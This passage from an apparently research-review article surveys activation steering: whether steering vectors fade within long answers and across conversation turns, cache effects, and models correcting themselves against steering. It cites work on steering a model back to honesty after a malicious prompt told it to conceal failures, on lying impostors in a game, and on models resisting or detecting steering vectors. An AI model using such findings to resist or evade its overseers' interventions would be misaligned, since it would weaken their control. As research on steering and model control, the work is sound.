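The brief push was not necessarily a small one, because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration. They also worked out how strong a push at one token must be to replace weaker pushes at many. If a_i is the attention that a later token pays to position i, then strength λ at a set of positions S corresponds to strength

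β* = λ · (Σ a_i over S) / a_j

at the single position j. If the later token attends equally to 128 steered positions, a strength of 0.1 at each of them corresponds to 12.8 at one. The match is only approximate, because a changed token also attracts a different amount of attention, and it assumes that the rest of the text stays fixed. In OLMo 3 7B, β* did give the closest match among the strengths tested. But matching what one attention head passes on at one moment doesn't guarantee the same behaviour over a whole answer.

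How the effect survives is less clear. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a prompt asking for a drug synthesis. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse, and the opening word could account for everything after it. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, since the model writes out its reasoning between the push and the final answer. Zhu and Zhu name two candidates, a lasting internal state and the generated text itself, and write that their experiments don't distinguish between them. (Reasoning text can keep an effect going after steering stops, as a later section describes.)

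Some older results suggest that the first word of an answer can account for much of a steering effect. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-9B on grade-school mathematics problems with the average difference between activations on prompts with and without worked examples. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 53.4%, and the steered model consistently began its answers with "First". Starting the answer with "First" and not steering gave 53.9%, so the vector seems to have had no further effect on accuracy after that word.

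The same comparison gave a different result for a vector that makes a model write JSON, a structured data format. Xie added this vector at every step. All the steered answers began with "fastjson", and 97.6% of them met the format requirement. Supplying "fastjson" as the first word worked less well than steering, so the vector's effect was not limited to choosing the first word.

Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong token. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the past tense while it copied the sentence "It is snowing." Adding the vector at the generated token just before the verb produced "It was snowing." Adding it at the verb changed nothing, presumably because the model had already chosen "is". Adding it at every generation step produced "It was a day", which is in the past tense but no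 longer about snow.

Steering the prompt worked only when the vector covered every token of the verb. These comparisons use three example sentences per task, too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they show that a vector can seem to have worn off when the model has passed the point where the behaviour is determined. A score by position should therefore cover places where the model could still display the trait.

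### Separating the push, the cache and the text

Pre-filling, described in the first section, lets a researcher measure how much of a steering effect survives in the cache and how much in the words already written. The researcher steers an answer for 200 tokens, then continues it in three ways: with the steering still on, with the steering off but the cache intact, and with the steering off after pre-filling. A fourth answer, unsteered from the start, is the baseline.

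Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next 100 tokens score 80, 50, 45 and 10 in these four cases. The continuing push then contributes 80 − 50 = 30 points, the cache 50 − 45 = 5, and the text 45 − 10 = 35. This result would mean that the model's own words do more than the continuing push to sustain the trait. Each case needs many sampled continuations, because one chance word choice can change the rest of a continuation.

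In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered copies of the same model with different random vectors, in which 99.7% of the entries were zero. They then gave the finished texts to an unsteered copy and tried to identify from its activations which vector had produced each text. As with pre-filling, any trace of the steering in those activations must come from the text alone.

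A small classifier identified which of two vectors had steered Llama-3.1-8B for 90.5% of individual tokens. When its predictions for the tokens in each text were combined by vote, it was right for 99.1% of texts. It was still right for 89.3% of texts after a separate model had heavily paraphrased them, so the trace left by steering doesn't depend entirely on the exact wording.

Ardoin and colleagues also plotted the results by position. The classifier did little better than guessing at the earliest tokens and improved as the text went on. The unsteered model's activations aligned increasingly with the vector used to produce the text, while their alignment with other vectors stayed around zero or below.

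This is the opposite of fading, but it doesn't show that the steering grew stronger. Each token's activation draws on all the text before it, so later activations combine more evidence. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after 10 tosses but easy after 500, even though its bias never changes. The experiment also used random vectors, so there was no trait to score.

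It does show that words written under steering move an unsteered model's activations towards the steering vector, which is necessary for the effect to carry over through the text. The branching experiment above would test whether the activations move far enough to change what the model writes next.

### Doubt in long mathematical answers

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) directly measured a steered behaviour by position in the answer. Reasoning models often interrupt their work with remarks such as "Wait" or "Hmm" and check it again. Vitenko built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B carry on instead. One model describes an activation in words, and the description is rewritten to predict the next step of the solution instead of a doubt. Another model turns both descriptions back into activations, and the vector is the rewritten description's activation minus the original's.

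In the test of long answers, Vitenko scaled this vector to the same length as the residual stream and added it at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer. The 120 questions were mostly grade-school problems. Vitenko counted a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contained one of 13 English words or phrases. The control was a matched random vector.

| Paragraphs | Doubtful, unsteered | Doubtful, steered | Doubtful, random vector |
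|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. The random vector made little difference. Repetition didn't increase over the course of the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about as long as before. This is evidence that the model hadn't merely broken down.

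The vector also worked when steering started late. In another experiment, Vitenko let the model think without steering until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row, typically after about 540 tokens. Steering from that point cut the remaining thinking from an average of 2,388 tokens to 588.

But the level curve is ambiguous in the way described above, because the researcher renewed the push at every paragraph break and the score depends on the first sentence after it. Each measurement therefore reflects the vector's effect just after a push. The curve shows that the model's response to a new push doesn't weaken over 50 paragraphs, but it can't show how long one push would last.

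Vitenko measured how much of the steering effect the cache carries forward. The model processed 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) twice, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it. The vector changed the probabilities of tokens directly after a steered break by a median factor of 793. It could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than about 20%. In the toy model's terms, very little of the effect carried over through the cache.

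That seems to conflict with Beckmann and Butlin's finding that editing the cache alone can change how a model describes itself, but they altered the entries for all of its past answers, whereas paragraph breaks make up only about 3% to 5% of the tokens in the test of long answers. Vitenko suggests this sparseness as a reason why the edits don't build up. (Build-up from steering at every token is a problem across conversation turns, which the next section covers.)

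The cache test may also miss the effect on the tokens that matter most. The first tokens of a paragraph mostly determine whether the model expresses doubt, and the steering applied at those tokens hides any contribution from the cache. Most other tokens continue a sentence or a calculation, and their probabilities would hardly change even if the model were somewhat less likely to express doubt. Both runs also use the same words, so the test doesn't measure any effect carried by the words themselves.

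The position curve also has limitations. At full strength, the steered counts are already close to zero, so a moderate weakening of the effect might not show. On another set of 400 questions, halving the steering strength lowered the share of doubt removed only from 89.9% to 83.0%. Steering also shortens the answers, so the steered figures in the last rows probably come from fewer paragraphs, and from different questions, than the unsteered figures beside them.

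Counting English markers can also miss doubt. When Vitenko banned the marker words in a separate comparison, the model kept checking its work in Chinese. Under full-strength steering on competition problems, it switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers. This may have happened less often in the position test, where the questions were much easier. Still, a judge that reads for meaning would be a better check than a list of words.

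### The case for natural fading

The evidence that a constantly applied vector fades within one answer is weak. In the clearest test of the effect by position in the answer, Vitenko found no fading, but the test covered only one behaviour, one small model and one very high strength. Zhu and Zhu found that effects often last without continued steering. Their sentiment and politeness tasks are closer to character traits than doubt about arithmetic is, but they measured success over whole answers, so we can't tell whether the politeness fades towards the end.

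Some researchers consider fixed vectors unsuited to long texts. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports, calls a fixed vector brittle because a model writing its own text drifts from the path it follows when processing reference texts. Its method therefore computes a new adjustment from the model's current state at each step. This is a plausible reason for the design, but evidence of fading would require a curve showing that the fixed vector's effect shrinks as the text gets longer.

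Schedules that weaken the steering on purpose are easy to mistake for such evidence. Xie used the strength

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where t counts generation steps from 0, and ω and k set how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, it drops from 400 to 25 by the third step and to about 1 by the eighth. Any decline in the steering along this schedule is the researcher's choice.

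Xie chose a decaying schedule because strong constant steering overwhelmed the model, which is almost the opposite of the effect fading. Under that steering, the model wrote "Since Since Since" and never got to the problem. Xie wanted the vector to start a step-by-step solution and the model to finish it unaided. On mathematics, slower decay (k = 1 or 2) gave worse results than faster decay (k = 3 or 4), so reducing the steering quickly helped on this task.

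Zhu and Zhu compared linear and exponential schedules of this kind with steering only one or five tokens in OLMo 3 7B. The gradual schedules gave stronger control in several settings, but they didn't consistently beat brief steering on both control and accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that the first two tokens supply most of the information about whether steering will succeed. Together, these results suggest that the start of an answer has an outsized influence, but they don't show that a vector becomes less effective later on.

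A trait direction such as malice would need a stricter test than any of these. The steering should be weak enough that the trait score can still rise or fall, and the curve should track the same answers from beginning to end. If the score then fell while coherence stayed high and the unsteered curve stayed level, that would be good evidence that the effect fades.

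## Tracking the effect over many conversation turns

In a conversation, each new answer builds on the user's messages, which were written without the steering vector, and on all the earlier steered answers. By the tenth turn, the model may be attending to thousands of steered tokens while the researcher is still adding the vector to new ones. The trait could fade as user text accumulates, or the quality of the answers could deteriorate as steered text accumulates.

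### Scoring each turn

The researcher first has to decide where the user messages come from. A fixed script gives the model the same messages in every condition. A second model playing the user is more realistic because it can respond to the first model's answers, but one odd answer early on can then change the rest of the conversation.

A judge model scores each answer once for the trait and once for coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used one scale from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and another for fluency, structure and grammar. A judge model that sees one answer at a time can't detect repetition of earlier answers, so they also measured repetition within each answer (the share of four-token sequences that recur) and across turns (the share of four-token sequences, and of whole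 sentences, that match earlier text). Repetition across turns rises in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so these measurements mean little without an unsteered run for comparison.

To summarise the scores, a researcher can fit a straight line through them. With s_t for the score at turn t, and s̄ and t̄ for the averages, its slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(s_t − s̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

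The slope and the final level can rank models differently. Suppose one model scores 90 at turn 1 and falls linearly to 70 at turn 20. Its slope is −1.05 per turn. Another scores 90 at turn 1, drops to 70 at turn 2 and stays there. Its slope is only −0.29, although it starts and ends at the same scores as the first and does worse at every turn in between. A third starts at 40, barely above the unsteered model, and ends at 38. It has the flattest slope of the three because its score had little room to fall. Slopes therefore need to be reported with the starting and final levels, and preferably with the whole curve.

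### Twenty turns with a fixed vector

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B with five concepts. An ordinary opening request was followed by 19 fixed follow-ups that never named the subject, so the model had to get it from earlier turns. The main measure was the share of replies that a judge rated as both fluent and expressing the concept.

With Panickssery and colleagues' ordinary contrastive steering, this share fell from 36% to 10%. It fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt requesting the concept. With Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers and was the best of the older steering methods, it fell from 52% to 37%.

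A joint score can fall because replies drop the concept or because they become less fluent, and from the figures, both seem to have occurred. With the paper's own method, the share of replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98% while the joint share fell, so the share that expressed the concept but weren't fluent must have grown from about 2% to about 18%. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent, but more of them dropped the concept. With ordinary contrastive steering, the replies collapsed into repetition loops.

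The new method differs from the old one in how it cleans the vector. It starts with the target concept's mean activation and subtracts the average of all the concepts' means. It then keeps only the part of this difference that lies in directions where the target's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples. This is supposed to remove irrelevant content, such as a topic that happens to be common in the examples. In a separate single-answer test where about 90% of the examples came from one topic, the uncleaned vector's score dropped by 46% and the cleaned vector's by 12%.

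Irrelevant content in a steering vector could do more damage in a conversation, since the researcher adds it at every token of every answer. That may be why the cleaned vector lasted better, but the 20-turn test can't confirm it, because ordinary contrastive steering was already failing on almost two thirds of the first replies. The steering strengths were also tuned only on the first turn, and the best strength for one answer may be too high for twenty.

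### How steered states could accumulate in the cache

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* attributes the decline of the older steering methods to a persistent key-value cache. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) also cites *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that steering in the residual stream degrades over ten turns. *Prompt-Activation Duality* proposes intervening in the attention mechanism instead.

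According to the cache explanation, the model attends to the altered cache entries from its earlier answers while the researcher is also adding the vector to the new tokens. The new tokens are therefore steered twice, once directly and once through the earlier entries, and their own cache entries store both effects. As a result, a steering strength that was right for the first answer becomes too high for later ones.

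A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose steering shifts every stored value at a steered position by the same amount δ. A later token mixes the stored values with attention weights a_i that add up to 1, so what it reads shifts by

δ · Σ a_i (over the steered positions)

which is δ multiplied by the share of attention that goes to steered text. Take a system prompt of 200 tokens, user messages of 50 and answers of 250, and assume that attention is spread evenly. When the model begins its second answer, 250 of the 550 tokens before it are steered, or 45%. The share is 69% at the fifth answer, 76% at the tenth and 81% at the thirtieth, and it can never exceed 83%.

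Real attention is far from even, and higher layers repeat the process, so the total could be several times larger than one layer's share. But the number of layers is fixed and the attention weights always add up to 1, so for a given text, the cache's contribution should grow quickly over the first few turns and then level off.

The effect of the words in the transcript has no such limit. If an overly strong push makes the model repeat a phrase, the phrase stays in the transcript, the model copies it later, and each copy makes the next one more likely. So if a conversation is still getting worse between turns 10 and 20, the transcript is a more likely cause than the cache alone. The 20-turn test doesn't include a run that recomputes the history without steering, so it can't separate the two causes.

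### Constant displacement and growing repetition

Herbster and colleagues measured what happens inside the model over the course of a conversation. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt telling it to conceal its failures or to be dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A second copy of the model played the user. In the honesty test, the user pressed for one concealed fact per turn over 5 turns, in 20 scenarios. In the compassion test, a distressed user sought support for 10 turns, in 40 conversations.

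With a steering vector of fixed strength, neither trait faded over the turns. The model's internal displacement (how far its answers lay along the steering direction, compared with those of a well-behaved model) also stayed high. In the compassion test, however, the answers became less coherent, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18%.

In the honesty test, answers stayed coherent and repetition within them stayed below 5%, even though the honesty vector was stronger than the compassion vector. It was four times the average gap between honest and dishonest answers, while the compassion vector was twice the corresponding gap. Steering at a large multiple of the natural gap is therefore not enough to cause loops. However, the honesty conversations were only half as long, and the user asked about something new each turn, while a distressed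 user may invite the same reassurance repeatedly.

Herbster and colleagues compared the fixed vector with two methods that steer only when needed. Both methods measure how far a token's activation lies along the steering direction, ρ, and compare it with a threshold m that separates good answers from bad ones. They leave tokens at or above the threshold unchanged. When ρ is below m, one method moves the activation to a fixed target above the threshold. The other adds 2α(m − ρ) to ρ, which for α = 1 reflects the activation to the same distance above the threshold.

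If m = 0, for example, the reflecting method with α = 1 moves a token at −3 to 3 and one at −0.5 to 0.5, and leaves one at 2 unchanged. A fixed push of 4 would move them to 1, 3.5 and 6, so the last token would move much further from m even though it was already on the good side.

This difference matters more as the conversation goes on. Once the model has written several compassionate answers, many of its new tokens should already lie above the threshold, so the selective methods do not change them. Consistent with this, the displacement under the selective methods stayed far below the fixed vector's and moved towards the level of the well-behaved model. Both selective methods maintained the trait and coherence over all ten turns. Repetition within answers rose modestly with the target method and stayed level with the reflecting method.

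These results suggest that the fixed vector steers the model too strongly. If the compassion direction encoded an aim to comfort the user, the model would try something else when its first attempt failed. Instead, the model with the fixed vector increasingly repeated itself, which looks more like an exaggerated manner of speaking. However, the steering method could be responsible, since steering this strongly might also disrupt a real aim.

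The selective methods also affected the outcome of a longer interaction. In a version of the game *Among Us*, language models play either crewmates or impostors, and the impostors have to lie to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the reflecting method. The effect lasted long enough to affect who won, but a win rate doesn't show whether the impostors stayed honest or gave themselves away once.

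*DIAL* (2026) also steers only when needed, but computes a new direction and threshold for every token. A small trained network derives them from the text of an instruction, the model's current state and the 16 most recent states it has edited. The user chooses an adherence level α, which the method defines through next-token probabilities:

p_α ∝ p_base^(1 − α) · p_prompted^α

Here p_base is the model's distribution without the instruction, and p_prompted is its distribution with the instruction. At α = 1 the model behaves as if the instruction were in the prompt, and at α = 2 the instruction has a stronger effect. If a word has a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.2 with it, its weight at α = 2 is 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4. The weights of all the words are then rescaled to add up to 1.

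Two features of this design address the problems of long conversations. First, the network is trained on text that the steered model wrote, so its training data includes the kind of context its own edits create, whereas a contrastive vector usually comes from unsteered text. Second, the memory lets each edit depend on the edits just before it. But the memory covers only 16 tokens, about a sentence, so it can't alone show that an answer repeats one from five turns ago.

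### Thirty turns in an occupational role

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, and the only one that compares a kept cache with a recomputed one. They built vectors for six occupations in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: a lawyer who handles mergers, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. Each model answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the others'. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's activation under its default prompt from its activation in the role. They then averaged the differences, giving the two groups of questions equal weight.

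The vectors passed every geometric check in both models. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each vector 30 times, and the average cosine between extractions for the same role was about 0.9 or more. Each extraction was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role. Even the vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, who share most of their knowledge, were about 50° apart in Qwen and 37° apart in Llama.

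In single answers, though, the vectors steered Qwen well and Llama hardly at all. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role, and an answer succeeded if it scored 3 and was coherent. Steering raised Qwen's success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, about as high as a role prompt did. Llama's rate rose by only 7 percentage points, and only when it always chose the most likely next token. In an exploratory search over layers and strengths, steering raised the mean role score in 37 of 70 combinations for Qwen and none of 103 for Llama.

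To check whether roles were the problem, they built a vector for answering in French. It produced clean, coherent French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers and in none of Llama's. In Llama, it shifted the language but ruined the text. The problem with steering Llama is therefore not specific to roles. It may be specific to this set-up, since Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model with directions that contrast a trait with its opposite rather than with the default.

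This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding, which concerned how well individual training pairs align with the vector. An average over 90 questions can be the same in every extraction even if individual questions give conflicting results.

For the conversation test, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition. The table gives the mean role score, from 0 to 3, for the first and last five turns.

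| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector, history recomputed | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Vector, steered cache kept | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the role weakened in every condition. It lost 0.10 points with steering and 0.18 with prompting, but the rates of decline did not differ reliably (p = 0.071). With the prompt and vector together, the role started strongest but declined faster than with the prompt alone (p = 0.006) and ended at about the same level.

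These losses are larger than they look on a scale from 0 to 3, because almost every answer gets at least a 2, even without steering. Based on the reported distribution of grades, unsteered Qwen averaged about 2.09 in the single-answer test. Relative to that baseline, the steered role's lead shrank from 0.33 to 0.23 and the prompted role's from 0.28 to 0.10. This comparison is rough because the baseline comes from single answers, not unsteered conversations.

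Over the last five turns on Qwen, steered answers succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than prompted ones (p = 0.044). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues call this lead suggestive, since they chose the window after seeing the first results, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Counting answers cut off at 512 tokens as failures may also have inflated the lead, because it affected 35.0% of prompted answers in turns 21 to 30 and only 8.9% of steered ones. But the lead was still 14.6 points when they left out the cut-off answers.

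In Llama, the steered role declined more slowly than the prompted role (p = 0.049), but its success rate was 8.5 points lower over the whole conversation. The steered role had little room to fall because its success rate was only 11.1% at the first turn, compared with 44.4% for the prompted role. Its slower decline therefore doesn't by itself show that steering lasts longer.

### Why keeping the steered cache made little difference

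The conditions in the two middle rows of the table test the cache account. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens the model was generating. In their ordinary steered condition, they pre-filled the conversation so far before each answer, so the words written under steering carried over but the steered cache entries did not. In the other condition, the model reused the cache from its earlier steered answers. If steered entries make later answers worse, the second condition should decline faster. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant on either model (p = 0.66 on Qwen and 0.33 on Llama).

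This seems to contradict the cache account of why steering degrades over ten or twenty turns, but the test may have been too small to detect the effect. The role did decline slightly more with the kept cache on both models, by 0.12 points instead of 0.10 on Qwen and by 0.27 instead of 0.13 on Llama. On Qwen, the slope with the kept cache, measured against the prompt, had a margin of error of about 0.005 points per turn, or about 0.15 points over 30 turns. That is nearly half of the steered role's initial lead over an unsteered single answer, and a test with 18 conversations could easily miss a cache effect of that size.

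The choice of measure may matter more. In the 20-turn test and the compassion test, the damage appeared as loops and falling coherence, while the trait held up or grew stronger. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared slopes of the role score, which might not reflect this kind of damage. As a secondary figure, they reported that between turns 21 and 30 on Qwen, 23.3% of answers reached the 512-token limit with the kept cache, compared with 8.9% when the model recomputed the history. This could be a sign of looping, since a model stuck in a loop tends to continue until it is cut off. But the answers may just have been longer, and prompted answers hit the limit more often than answers in either steered condition. On Llama, the share was 3.3% in both steered conditions.

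Steering strength could also explain the difference. Stronger steering should contaminate the cache more, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose strengths that kept coherence above a minimum. On Qwen, they used a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation. A role prompt changes the activations by only about a tenth of their length, so the vector was about two and a half times as large as the change a role prompt makes. On Llama, the steering was weaker and hardly produced the role, so there was little to contaminate the cache. Because the papers measure strength in different units, we can't tell from the published figures whether the 20-turn test used stronger steering.

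The decoding method may also have contributed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so makes loops more likely once a phrase has begun to repeat. The Qwen role conversations used random sampling, which makes a loop more likely to break.

The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of what was measured and how strong the steering was. The role study gives no good evidence that a steered cache weakens a role over time at moderate strength, but it leaves open whether such a cache makes the writing worse. An experiment could run the same conversations with a kept cache and a recomputed one at several strengths, and score coherence and repetition at every turn. This would show whether the loops come from the words in the conversation or from the stored states.

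### Drift without steering

A model's character can also change during a conversation without steering, and a steered model may drift for the same reasons. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier work in which system prompt instructions lost their influence within eight rounds of conversation, and the roles they set by prompting also weakened on both models. On Qwen, steered and prompted roles declined at similar rates, even though steering was applied at every token and the prompt was only a few sentences at the start of the conversation. This suggests a common cause, such as the growing influence of the conversation itself, rather than something specific to steering.

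Lu and colleagues tracked the drift described earlier along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default character from the other roles it can play. Models drifted away from the Assistant in conversations with vulnerable users but not during coding work. A prompted role that weakens presumably moves the other way, towards the default. If so, drift doesn't always end at the same character. It depends on what the conversation is about, which fits a disposition evoked by the text better than a fixed character to which the model returns.

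In unsteered drift, the model's internal position along the axis changes, and its behaviour changes with it. When a fixed vector failed in the compassion test of Herbster and colleagues, the position did not change but the quality of the text fell. A researcher can tell the two apart by recording both the position and the judge's scores at each turn, but also needs to run the same conversation without steering to see how much the position would have moved anyway.

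The content of the conversation can also strengthen or weaken the vector's effect. Distressed users can move a model away from its default Assistant character, and every conversation in the compassion test involved a distressed user. Their messages may account for some of the lasting compassion. Testing the same vector over 30 turns of debugging, where models tend to stay in the Assistant character, would show how much of the effect the vector can sustain alone.

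The role vectors may contain the Assistant Axis. Between 36% and 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen, and between 65% and 84% in Llama, lay along one direction that all six roles shared. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest that this direction might be a general shift that comes with adopting any role, and that comparing it with the Assistant direction could identify it. By itself, the shared part raised Qwen's success rate by only 4.4 points, while the part specific to each role raised it by 16.9. If the shared part is the Assistant Axis, a researcher could check whether a role fades over 30 turns because the model moves back towards the Assistant or because it loses the part specific to that role.

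## Self-correction while steering is still applied

A steering effect can also end abruptly while the researcher is still adding the vector at every token. Partway through an answer, the model writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance.

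In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards lists of human body positions. The model's first answer was to stand with crossed arms and count every "zap" felt in the body. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised, and explained how to count possible outcomes. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering was probably still affecting the text.

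### How the experiment works

McKenzie and colleagues tested five models on 38 requests for explanations, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. Without steering, the models' average scores ranged from 87.8 to 91.8 out of 100.

The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called a feature and usually has an automatically written label. For each request, McKenzie and colleagues excluded the 100 features most active in the model's ordinary answer, so that steering would pull the model off topic. Where features had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because an answer that drifts into Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as off topic than one that is too diplomatic.

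The researchers added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every generated token. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100. Most answers scored either very high or very low, so an average of 30 could mean that a third scored 90 and the rest 0. The researchers also applied a small penalty to repeated words, which suppresses loops like those that strong steering caused in the conversation tests.

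The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split an answer into separate attempts only where the text explicitly started again, as in "Let me try again", and then scored each attempt. A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first. Four other judge models agreed with one another and with Claude in 90% to 96% of cases on whether an answer contained more than one attempt.

### How often the models restarted

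Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts succeeded. The four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2) restarted in at most 1.2% of their answers and improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the true rate without steering is very likely below 0.04%.

The behaviour also appears with steering vectors that don't come from sparse autoencoder features. McKenzie and colleagues built such vectors by taking the 70B model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles and subtracting the average activation. In 278 answers steered with these vectors, the success rate was 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

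These restarts are too rare to explain a steep fall in a score plotted by position. Even if every successful restart removed all the steered content, the average score for that content would fall by less than 4 points out of 100. A larger drop would need another cause, or many recoveries that the judge didn't count.

The gap between the 70B model and the others may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model at layer 33, about 41% of the way through its layers, and the smaller models at 48% to 62%. They chose layer 33 because self-correction was clearer there, and they suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which the model can correct it. Steering all the models at the same relative depth would show how much of the gap remains.

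### Strength and instructions

Restarts should be most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and very strong steering breaks the text down before the model can recover. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues ran the 70B model at ten strengths around the typical threshold. Restarts peaked at 2.7% and successful restarts at 1.0%, both at strengths slightly below the threshold.

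These peaks are lower than the main results because every feature got the same strength at each step. Features differ in how strongly they affect the model, so one strength was too much for some and too little for others. There were only about 226 answers at each strength, so 2.7% is about six answers and 1.0% is about two. These counts are consistent with a peak at intermediate strength but are too small to locate it precisely.

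An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so it made the model restart more often but didn't make each restart more likely to succeed. Other wordings helped less, including ones that named the distracting concept and told the model to ignore it.

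Fine-tuning had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that wander off topic, admit it and start again. They trained only on the part from the admission onwards, so that the model wouldn't learn to wander. They report that the share of answers with a successful restart rose from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same however much of this data they used. They didn't steer the model during training, so it got no practice at correcting itself while being steered.

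### Detecting the problem in the text

The model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its own activations, or just because it is responding to the off-topic words it has just written. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues pre-filled the unsteered model's response with the opening of a steered, off-topic answer and let it continue.

The model restarted in 7.0% of cases after 500 characters of off-topic text, 13.5% after 1,100, 11.3% after 1,500 and 11.9% after 2,000, so the text can trigger a restart without steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering, which suggests that continued steering mainly interferes with the correction.

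In the comparison run, with steering on and no pre-filled text, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the test favoured prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, and so left out those on which the model corrected itself early. The runs also differed in their starting text as well as in steering, because the unsteered model continued text already known to be off topic, while the steered model had to write its own. Having the steered model continue the same openings would better test whether steering suppresses restarts.

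Similar corrections occur when no one has steered the model at all. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models on mathematical solutions that contained planted errors. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B often recovered, although neither is a specialised reasoning model. Some corrections in models of this kind began with "Wait a minute", while others fixed the error without mentioning it. (A later section considers steering in models that write a reasoning trace before they answer.)

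Training a model to detect steering vectors doesn't seem to help it resist them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and raised no false alarms. They then steered five of the models towards a plausible wrong answer on 150 factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often than they did without this training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate of wrong answers rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

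This is partly because the untrained models often became incoherent under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities, so it may have weakened resistance for reasons unrelated to detection. Still, a model that can report a vector evidently can't always cancel its effect.

### Staying on topic after the correction

Once a model has restarted, the vector continues to push it off topic at every token. The correction itself might be what keeps the model on track, since each new token follows a passage that is now about the right subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 answers in which the 70B model had corrected itself. They compared three kinds of steered text and scored only the continuation:

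| Text before the scored passage | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No added text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the passage after the correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The wording of the correction might explain some of the rest, since the model can learn what to avoid from an apology for discussing body positions but not from an ordinary passage about probability. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that the act of correcting may activate internal mechanisms that keep working afterwards, or that the model may use the disturbance itself to identify what to suppress.

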